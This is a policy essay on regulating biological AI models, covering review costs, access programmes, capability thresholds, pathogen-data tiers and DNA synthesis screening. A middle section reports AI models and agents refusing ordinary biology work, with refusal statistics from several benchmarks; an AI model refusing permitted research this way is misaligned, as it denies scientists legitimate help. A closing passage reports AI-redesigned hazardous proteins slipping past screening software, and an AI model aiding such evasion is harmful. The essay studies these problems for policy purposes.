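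Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's LLMs carried out protein design and chemistry tasks typical of early drug development. Anthropic adds that policy and operations cause many of the delays in developing a drug. A rule that slowed protein design by a month would therefore not necessarily delay a medicine by a month. The benefits documented so far are mostly to research, and it is less clear how many patients have benefited.

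### Delay, expense and closed models

Nobody seems to have measured how a compulsory wait would affect biology research groups. If developers released about 70 new biological AI models a month and each had to go through a six-week review, around 100 models would be waiting at any time. Most of those delays would do little harm, but a few might hold up a doctoral thesis or a response to an outbreak.

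The expense could be large compared with the cost of training. CodonBERT, a model that designs mRNA sequences, cost about $1,000 to train at cloud prices, according to *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. At the prices assumed in the worked example, a full review would cost 50 times as much as that training run, and even the short form would cost as much as the run. A research group's total budget would rise by a much smaller proportion, because salaries and data cost far more than computing. EBRC expects academic groups could not afford to run managed access, in which a developer lets only vetted users work with a model. Firm figures for what they would pay are hard to find.

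Closed weights would also make it harder to build on other people's work, since adapting a model usually requires its weights. Scientists who keep a copy of a model can repeat an old result exactly, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. But many developers in Epoch AI's database already withhold their weights, though no law requires it, so a rule against open weights would change nothing for them.

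The harm to research from withholding training data is better documented, at least for one model. EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of the open version of ESM3, which mainly disadvantaged virologists, including those who work on vaccines. EBRC warns that strict limits on access to biological data, which is already scarce, would also hold back useful models. It suggests well-organised central datasets with extra checks for the riskiest parts. These could leave most researchers better off than they are now by reducing the time they spend finding and cleaning data.

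### When an LLM refuses ordinary biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a filter sent almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected the frustration, but that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

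Anthropic narrowed the filter on August 7, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology. These subjects are hard to separate from medicine. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

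Companies chose these safeguards themselves, so regulation did not cause the refusals. But a law that punished companies for dangerous answers and never for needless refusals could lead to similar results, because every company would have a reason to block too much.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic complains that ChatGPT was still blocking routine work a year after the problem was first reported.

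Biologists may turn to open-weight models when other models refuse their questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on bede.im, describes a small test using a question about how to remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find the microbe causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. An open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote a full report in three and a half minutes for five cents. The molecular biologist who had written the question gave that report 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question marked by one person is too little evidence to rank the models. But if refusals push honest scientists towards open-weight models, the companies that monitor for misuse will see less biological research, and so will any government that relies on their reports.

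AI models differ widely in how often they refuse prompts about biological research. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, 2026) tested 19 frontier models on the same 141 prompts, grouped in sets of three that described the same kind of task at different levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models also failed to refuse a separate group of 15 prompts that every model should have refused.

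LatchBio's benchmark tested agents on 61 ordinary analyses and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Depending on the agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the ordinary analyses and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks. Many agents refused the ordinary analyses at least as often as the hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the agent had reasoned about the task. This is bad for science because users lose legitimate answers while hazardous tasks may still get through.

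A better filter can improve matters quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a test with 542 expert-written prompts. A model should refuse some of these prompts from general users because they are too hazardous, and answer the rest, which are harmless or borderline.

| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Permissible prompts answered |
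|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | About 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | About 97–99% |

Within a week, Opus 5.5 was answering 50% more permissible prompts while refusing almost every hazardous one. Many of its earlier refusals had therefore added nothing to its safety score. Those refusals might have stopped people who disguised a dangerous request, which is one reason Anthropic keeps a margin around the topics it blocks. *BioTIER*, which compared 52 models on the same test, found that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more questions about the rest of biology.

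No one yet knows how much research these refusals have delayed or prevented. A refusal rate does not show whether a researcher rephrased the question, lost an afternoon or gave up on a project. Funders could find out fairly cheaply by asking their grant holders.

### Who gets through the vetting?

AI companies mainly respond to these complaints by loosening the safeguards for users they have checked. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The programme is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company.

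OpenAI also has a family of life sciences models, GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only qualified business customers in the United States could use it at its launch in April 2026. They had to show that their research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit, that they had controls against abuse, and that only approved people would use the model, in a secure setting.

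By November, academics could apply too, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the academic route to laboratories at US universities. They can get free seats but cannot connect the model to their own software. Approval for one laboratory does not cover the rest of its university. The most capable version is in a separate tier that requires a further review. A laboratory abroad would have to apply through an institution with a business agreement, which a drug company can get more easily than a small public university can.

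Anthropic's programme has moved more slowly. In August, the company's *Expanding our support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models. Anthropic was then working with the US government on giving life scientists access to its strongest models, and had enrolled the first participants. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can now apply to use that model. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, which may be awkward for a hospital or a firm with trade secrets.

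These programmes could help most of the people a broad filter blocks, and some directly target public health. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI promises sponsored access for trusted developers of tools that prepare for biological threats. But the scientists closest to a neglected disease may be the least likely to qualify. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes answering the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease. The researcher had tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work to prevent disease.

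That is one person's experience, and eligibility rules do not show who applies or who is approved. If a government relies on these programmes to soften its own rules, it should require companies to publish approval rates and waiting times by country and type of institution. Without those figures, officials could easily take an end to complaints from large American laboratories as evidence that the exemption was working.

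### The rules for dangerous pathogens

American biologists have been subject to strict licensing for years, but only for certain work. The Federal Select Agent Program covers most people and organisations that hold, use or transfer pathogens and toxins on an official list. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program as a possible model for AI regulation.

A laboratory must register with one of two federal agencies before it can work with a listed agent. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and inspectors visit before granting approval. The laboratory needs plans to prevent theft, protect its staff and respond to accidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors may visit unannounced in between. Some experiments, such as certain attempts to make an agent resist drugs, require special permission.

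About 300 organisations were registered in 2016. By then officials had suspended or revoked around ten registrations, and by late 2021 they had prevented about ten experiments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk. The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations, but nobody can tell whether any of those laboratories would have caused an outbreak.

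The effect on science is no clearer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think it plausible that the rules have hindered research on defences against biological weapons, but describe the evidence as limited and mixed. Some of the effect would be hard to detect, because when a young scientist studies a different microbe to avoid the paperwork, there is no record of the experiments they would otherwise have done.

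The programme supports narrow rules better than broad ones. It imposes heavy duties, but a biologist who works on yeast never has to register. It also shows that a government can hire inspectors who understand the science. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because the programme's rules depend on controlling a physical object.

| | Listed pathogen or toxin | Biological AI model |
|---|---|---|
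| What officials regulate | A sample kept in a known laboratory | A file that people can copy in minutes |
| How they know it is dangerous | Scientists have already studied its effects | They may have to test the model, and later training can change the answer |
| How many there are | About 300 registered organisations in 2016 | More than 1,100 models from 76 countries in the Global Risk Index |
| What suspension achieves | The laboratory can no longer legally work with the sample | The developer stops, but other people keep their copies |

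The American list falls short even for pathogens, because it names agents that scientists already know to be dangerous and so can miss an engineered one. Canada has a list too, but it also requires a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work with new engineered pathogens. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same gap as the American list.

### Are models the wrong target?

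Ball's essay opposes any regulation of models. Ball argues that software is a form of knowledge, which people can copy, improve and share faster than a government can control it. Rules for the biggest companies offer only brief protection because smaller developers soon catch up. Ball's example is a model from the French company Mistral that matched the older GPT-3.5 with about a quarter as many parameters.

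Attackers would not obey such rules. Ball writes that to keep useful models from them, the government would have to remove open models, dangerous datasets and much AI-development software from the internet. That would require something like China's system of online censorship and would do enormous damage to science. But Ball accepts standards for particular uses, such as AI in medical devices, and compares this to schools choosing their textbooks without banning all the others.

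Ball would rather control the physical steps, because an attacker needs equipment and materials as well as a design. In Hyperdimensional, he recommends mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, export controls on the machines that make them, and identity checks on customers of data centres and automated laboratories. These measures would not affect most computational biologists. Many protein designers take a similar view. At a 2025 workshop described by EBRC, several argued that a design becomes a hazard only when someone makes it.

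The argument about enforcement is strongest for models that are already public, and an attacker with data and some skill could also train a small model privately. But a rule can work without attackers' cooperation if it changes what their suppliers do. The Select Agent Program requires laboratories to guard the pathogens they hold, which doesn't depend on terrorists registering. Similarly, requiring developers to check a model before publishing its weights could keep an attacker who ignores every law from downloading it.

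That protection lasts only until another group builds something similar. A four-month delay might be useful, but it would hardly justify years of paperwork for every university group.

Physical checks can also fail. EBRC supports them but calls them one of the last chances to stop a hazard, and thinks it would be better to spot a dangerous design earlier. It also expects designs to become more reliable, so that an attacker would need to make and test fewer of them. Identity checks would not stop a trusted scientist who misuses a licensed laboratory.

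Some of Ball's evidence is also out of date. Ball relied on RAND's small planning study and doubted that an LLM could add much to what was already online. Later studies of novices working at a computer have undermined that doubt, though laboratory trials have not. Ball's practical advice has held up better, and it does not rule out testing, since Ball later backed sharing new models with CAISI before release.

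### Understanding first

In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says that producing a biological weapon is far more complicated than the debate about AI suggests. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that governments should understand what biological AI models can really do before regulating them, because no one can assess the risk without knowing that.

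A regulator that doesn't know which abilities are dangerous will tend either to cover everything or to choose a convenient measure such as compute. Both mistakes would hinder researchers, which is a good reason not to restrict whole classes of models on the basis of a frightening scenario.

Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied at the same event that officials should also listen to what developers expect from the next generation of models. She suggested that automated laboratories might let someone find a new pathogen by trial and error with less expertise than it takes today. Cicero also co-wrote the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues that governments evaluate only a narrow group of biological AI models. According to Axios, they think this would address the potential risks without hampering academic freedom.

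Evaluating models would also give governments the understanding that Ouagrham-Gormley wants. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against bans and licences than against a duty to let someone test a few models. A settled answer may never come, because the models keep changing. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, published their explanation of the Active Site result in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended.

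Scientists have a self-interested reason to accept some rules now, because after a serious accident or attack involving AI, legislators would be under pressure to act within weeks and might care little about the harm to research. The Select Agent Program is a partial precedent, since Anderson-Samways and Acharya find that the government set it up largely in response to terrorist incidents. The sudden export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 showed how quickly researchers can lose a tool once officials become alarmed.

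This argument is limited because one could use it to defend almost any rule, and because a country with moderate rules might still overreact to a disaster. Moderate rules would help most if they made a disaster less likely or gave officials a better response to it than shutting everything down. If regulators already knew which models had dangerous abilities and who was using them, they could restrict those models and leave the rest of biology alone.

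## Can rules follow dangerous capabilities instead of types of model?

A government could try to restrict dangerous models without restricting other work in biology by basing its rule on what a model can do. The rule would cover any model with a capability of concern, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe biological harm. It would cover a small protein model that a university trained for $10,000 if the model had such an ability, but not a huge model that could only design industrial enzymes.

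### From pandemics back to abilities

The best-known version of this idea comes from two papers by overlapping groups, with several authors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues argued for a law. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) then identified which abilities matter most, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Both papers give priority to preventing outbreaks that grow into pandemics, and Pannu and colleagues add similar disasters among animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread can also kill large numbers of people, but they harm only those exposed to them.

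Pannu and colleagues then asked which AI abilities could help cause such an outbreak. They drew on biologists' decades of debate about which laboratory experiments need special review. American policy on this "dual-use research of concern" lists worrying outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome with an AI ability. For example, they matched experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible with a model's ability to design such a change. They gave priority to abilities that could produce a pathogen with pandemic potential. In 2025 they judged that scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their examples, which concerned evading immunity.

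Pannu and colleagues avoided a list of named pathogens like the Select Agent Program's, because such a list can miss engineered organisms and give officials a false sense of security about anything that isn't on it. They would keep pathogen lists to decide who may hold a physical sample.

An earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), criticised tests of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". The phrase is ambiguous, and it hardly applies to a model that takes in protein sequences and cannot discuss plans. A test for a dangerous capability does not depend on the user's intent, so it also covers accidents by scientists who mean no harm.

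Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a law under which a US federal agency would evaluate a narrow class of advanced models before release. The class would cover models trained with very large amounts of compute or especially sensitive data. The agency would test whether a model could plausibly be used to make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medicines. If the model exceeded a threshold set in advance, the agency could require the developer to limit access or keep the model on its own servers. The law would apply to companies as well as laboratories with federal grants.

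Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect such tests to show that the models of 2024 posed substantial risks. But Pannu and colleagues point out that a finding that most biological AI models lack these abilities would be very informative for officials and give them a good reason to leave those models alone.

### Deciding the response in advance

In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) recalls that the US national security adviser asked him whether to brief the president immediately, and that he advised waiting. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal a real emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

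An "if-then" rule applies the same discipline to AI. Officials decide beforehand that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, then a certain response follows. The National Academies' proposal to treat new datasets as warning signs works this way. So do LLM developers' own capability thresholds, except that a developer can reinterpret its threshold after seeing the results. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in RAND Europe's workshops strongly supported such rules and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators.

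On December 8, 2026, RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an if-then framework for biological AI models. It describes hazardous capabilities and their risk thresholds, and matches the capabilities with policy responses. It argues that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI, and that current rules cannot respond to a new capability in near real time. Some of the responses are preparations that officials can make before a model reaches a threshold. These may be the most useful part, since a government that starts drafting a law only when a model crosses a threshold could easily need 18 months.

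Another RAND report from 2026, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, presents a method for assessing the risk that someone could use AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. Scores are useful because most abilities come in degrees. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on reviewing biological AI models, sets out what should raise a model's score:

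- it probably has several capabilities of concern;
- those capabilities are severe;
- they extend to many pathogens, especially ones that could cause a pandemic.

The paper gives general criteria but no formula. A formula would make reviewers more consistent, but a badly chosen one could mislead them. If reviewers added up points, a model with three moderate abilities worth 2 points each would outrank a model with one severe ability worth 5. That ranking could be wrong for a rule meant to prevent pandemics.

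### One trigger, followed through

Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, and names a measure that each one calls for.

| Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for designs from biological AI models |
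| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA sellers and automated laboratories, and of benchtop machines that make DNA |

The first two measures mainly help detect the trigger, while the third is a response to it. Without watermarks or something like them, a DNA seller might never learn that AI had produced a sequence, so a government would have to introduce them before the trigger occurs.

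To use the third trigger, officials would have to define "substantially" as a number. For example, a hypothetical rule could make wider screening compulsory within 90 days if a randomised trial shows with 95% confidence that an LLM makes novices at least 1.5 times as likely to complete a set of core laboratory tasks. The Active Site trial would not have met that condition, because its 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, extended below 1.5.

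Suppose a new trial of the same size produced roughly the result that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine, with 19 of 77 people succeeding with an LLM and 4 of 76 without one. The interval would run from about 1.7 to 13. Its lower end is above 1.5, so the rule would take effect and the 90 days would begin. If officials had written "twice as likely" instead of "1.5 times", the same result would not have triggered the rule. People will always disagree about where to set the threshold, but they are likely to argue more honestly before anyone knows whose model is about to cross it.

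A rule also needs to cover inconclusive evidence, such as the real Active Site result, which neither showed nor ruled out a 1.5-fold increase. At success rates as low as those in that trial, a study would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A sensible rule would therefore commit the government to paying for a larger trial whenever the interval was too wide to be conclusive.

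### Managed access

Crossing a threshold can lead to measures short of a ban. Chan and colleagues recommend tying preset thresholds to proportionate measures, including restricted deployment, closer monitoring, limits on releasing weights and tiered access.

Tiered access is a form of managed access in which users who pass stricter checks can use more of a model's functions. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the idea is still at an early stage for most university groups. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, based on interviews with more than 20 experts, proposes pilot projects for managed access and for built-in guardrails, such as software that flags risky inputs or outputs.

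Checking users costs money that academic developers may not have. *Know your scientist* proposes shifting much of the work to universities and other research institutions. A scientist would apply through their institution, which would confirm who they are and vouch for the project. The organisation hosting the model would only have to keep a list of institutions it trusts. This seems efficient, since institutions know their staff and many already have biosafety committees.

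Start-ups often have no such committee, so the paper suggests that an established institution could sponsor them. A university might hesitate to take responsibility for a company it does not control. Sponsorship would also offer little protection if the institution itself were the source of the risk. The military research institute in Anthropic's chikungunya case, for instance, would presumably have vouched for its own scientists.

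*BioTIER* lists other weaknesses. Approved users can share their credentials, attackers can fake them, and an identity check does not reveal someone's intentions. Institutions also differ in how well they oversee their staff. For these reasons, *BioTIER* would keep restrictions on the most dangerous listed pathogens even for verified researchers.

Managed access still has some value if it limits use of a model to a few thousand identifiable scientists instead of anyone with a computer. It can also leave records for investigators. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to log biological designs that others can verify. They warn that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them, and recommend working out who would govern the system before spending more on the technology.

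### Restricting the data

A developer can also leave the most hazardous data out of training, and the evidence so far suggests that this weakens the model's dangerous abilities. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are both examples. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how changes affect human viruses. The protection can fail if a model's weights are open and someone else has the missing data.

That weakness is an argument for guarding the data as well. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data. The table simplifies them.

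| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which means nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses more contagious or harmful, or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the use, inside a secure research environment |
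| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening beforehand, inside a secure research environment |

These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. They would apply only to new data, so nobody would try to withdraw data that is already public. Officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good.

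In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the place that holds the data instead of receiving a copy, and only results that have passed a check come out. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has shown that it works for large-scale AI training. It would also be expensive, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

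The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data inside such an environment could not leave it either, so the decision about the data would also determine whether the model could be open. Developers who used only level 0 data would face no new restrictions. If the data needed to make open models dangerous were hard to obtain, governments would have less reason to worry about open models in general.

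The plan depends on an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the detailed rules. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want the new system to avoid the faults of earlier American oversight. Committees that control access to human genetic data, for instance, can take months to decide, and scientists can rarely appeal. The new system would guarantee deadlines for decisions and let scientists appeal to an independent body. A project's lead scientist would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification.

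The paper follows its own advice about clear rules less well. It criticizes American policy for making scientists guess whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", then uses the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. The board would have to replace the phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them.

The framework also assumes that the most dangerous data are experimental measurements of what a virus does, because its genetic sequence alone reveals too little. Yet several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will function. If larger models can do this reliably, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their levels hypotheses that researchers still have to test.

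Data move easily across borders, so the plan would also need similar rules in every country with major biological laboratories. Scientists may resist, but a secure archive could give them better-organised data in return. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* uses tiered data sharing as a case study of measures that could serve both research and security.

### Finding the models that qualify

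Officials cannot know whether a rule based on capabilities covers a model until someone has tested the model, but testing is a large part of the burden that the rule was supposed to spare developers of harmless models. The rule could even reward developers for not testing, since a group that never tested its model could truthfully say that it knew of no dangerous capabilities.

Bloomfield and colleagues deal with this by using compute and data to decide which models get tested, and capability to decide what happens next. Their approach therefore still requires a choice of scope. If the entry conditions miss a small model trained on unexpected data, the rules will not require anyone to test what it can do. The two-step example of a short form followed by a full review has the same weakness, though it would cover more models at the first step.

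Testing only the models that seem most likely to be dangerous also makes positive results more reliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a safe test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. If officials tested all 1,000, they would get 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If they first picked out 30 models, 6 of them dangerous, they would get about 5 correct alarms and 1 false one. They would also miss the 4 dangerous models they left out, so the outcome depends on the initial selection as well as the test.

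Selecting models by their dangerous capabilities is feasible, as Zakaria's team showed with the Global Risk Index. But the team assessed existing models, while a regulator would want to act before release. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes "upstream" reviews, which would judge a model by the abilities reviewers expect it to have, while the developer could still change the training data. But the reviewers could be wrong, as most forecasters of the Active Site trial were, even though that trial used existing models.

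### When a safe test misleads

*Virologist Opinions* asked virologists what evidence would show that an AI model could design a novel pathogen. Most said it would take laboratory data, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. Many also found the question hard to answer because "novel pathogen" has no clear definition.

Laboratory proof of that kind would mean making the pathogen. The US government has therefore asked for what it calls "peaceful proxy" tests, according to Pannu and colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest one that checks whether AI-run robots can make a harmless microbe without human help. The threshold would be based on the share of steps that AI has automated.

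A proxy test can exaggerate the threat if the harmless microbe is easier to work with than a dangerous one, or understate it if the evaluators have too little time. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 reused ProteinGym, a set of tests that scientists had built to compare models on ordinary protein tasks. A poor score suggests that a model is weak at those tasks, but it is weaker evidence about abilities the tests leave out.

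The best reply is to require stronger evidence for more burdensome responses. A worrying computational result could justify delaying the release of a model's weights by a few weeks, or a period of managed access while evaluators look more closely. A permanent restriction should require much more evidence. The virologists set a reasonable standard for claiming that AI has designed a new pathogen, but a government that applied that standard before taking any action could not act until someone had made one.

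### Harmless parts, dangerous combinations

*From capability uplift to capability governance* describes AI-enabled biology as a "stack" of data, models, agents and laboratories, and argues that no single layer determines the risk. An LLM agent that ran two models might cross a threshold that neither model crosses on its own.

Evaluators cannot test every combination of models, since the 57 in the Global Risk Index alone form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three. They could instead test each new biological AI model with the best available LLM agent and a few popular companion models, which would catch the combinations people are most likely to use. The result would not last, because a better agent might appear a month later. A model's clearance would need an expiry date, or officials would have to repeat the test whenever agents improved markedly. Neither measure would help much once the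 model's weights were openly released.

It is also unclear who should have to comply. If three models are dangerous only together, a rule might apply to whichever developer released its model last, even if that model contributed least. Panjabi's triggers partly avoid this problem because they concern what people can do with AI, whichever models they use. But then no single developer is responsible, and most of the response is left to governments, laboratories and DNA sellers.

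### Lists that could help attackers

Attackers can learn what to look for from a published list of capabilities of concern. This is a minor worry for a list as general as the one Pannu and colleagues use, since much the same list was already public in American policy on laboratory research. Model names and test questions would be far more useful to an attacker. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments consider a secure system through which developers could share tests with one another and with officials without making them public.

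However, keeping thresholds secret conflicts with the demand for clear rules. A university group cannot comply with a threshold it is not allowed to see, but publishing precise definitions like the Pathogen Data Board's would show outsiders which data experts consider most dangerous. Officials could describe the capability publicly in general terms and give the exact threshold only to developers whose models might reach it. That would be manageable with 30 developers but probably not with several hundred, because one of them would eventually leak the threshold.

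Enforcement can also reveal that a model is dangerous, for example when a regulator orders a developer to take down a popular open model. A review before release avoids this, because officials can ask for changes to a model that nobody else has yet.

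## Can checks on DNA orders make broad AI rules less necessary?

Officials who regulate models by capability still have to find the dangerous ones and test them. They could avoid much of that work by putting safeguards at the step where a design is physically made, as Ball and several protein designers recommend. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order the same way whether the design came from a frontier LLM, a small university model, a private copy of an open-weight model or no AI at all. The paperwork would fall mainly on these companies and their customers, so a group that only builds biological AI models would have little of it to do.

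### How sellers check an order

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed how someone might misuse made-to-order DNA. Industry took the first steps to prevent this. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for DNA sellers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

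*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks. In the customer check, the seller confirms who is ordering, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense. In the sequence check, software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the match is close enough, a person reviews the order. The match often has an innocent explanation, such as a vaccine laboratory needing part of a virus. If the reviewer is not satisfied, the seller can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

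Sellers need both checks because a respected institution can employ a malicious scientist, and a false identity may fool the customer check. Neither check covers what happens to the DNA after delivery, so *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's ASPR, also recommends that customers verify anyone they pass a sequence of concern to and keep a record of the transfer.

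### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal research money. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

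To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen all but the shortest orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers and their software for weaknesses, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

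An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so university administrators will have a strong reason to enforce the policy.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This does nothing about the many machines already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

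The biggest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any seller. A seller with both federal and private customers may screen them all, but one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The policy also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing funding, and a future president could revise it.

### Bills to cover everyone

Congress could close the domestic gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make screening mandatory for every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also require audits and adversarial tests. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a bipartisan House bill has been with the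 Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on August 31.

NTI wants the sponsors to combine the Senate and House bills into one law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so members would have to reintroduce them.

Mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders have unusually broad support. On June 3, 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for both. The letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), was also signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, and Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted that passage to the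 White House science office three weeks later.

The AI companies have an interest in a law on DNA orders, since it would put the costs on DNA makers. But the DNA makers signed too. A universal rule would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

Other governments are also promoting DNA screening. The UK published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory in the EU. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign sellers that want American customers would have to follow them. This might work well for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its home market could ignore American rules.

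### Can the software recognise an AI-redesigned protein?

DNA sellers check ordered sequences for resemblance to known hazards, but a customer can submit a design that no one has seen before. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers tested how much this matters.

A team used AI to generate DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test whether screening software would flag the variants. The software was inconsistent and missed thousands.

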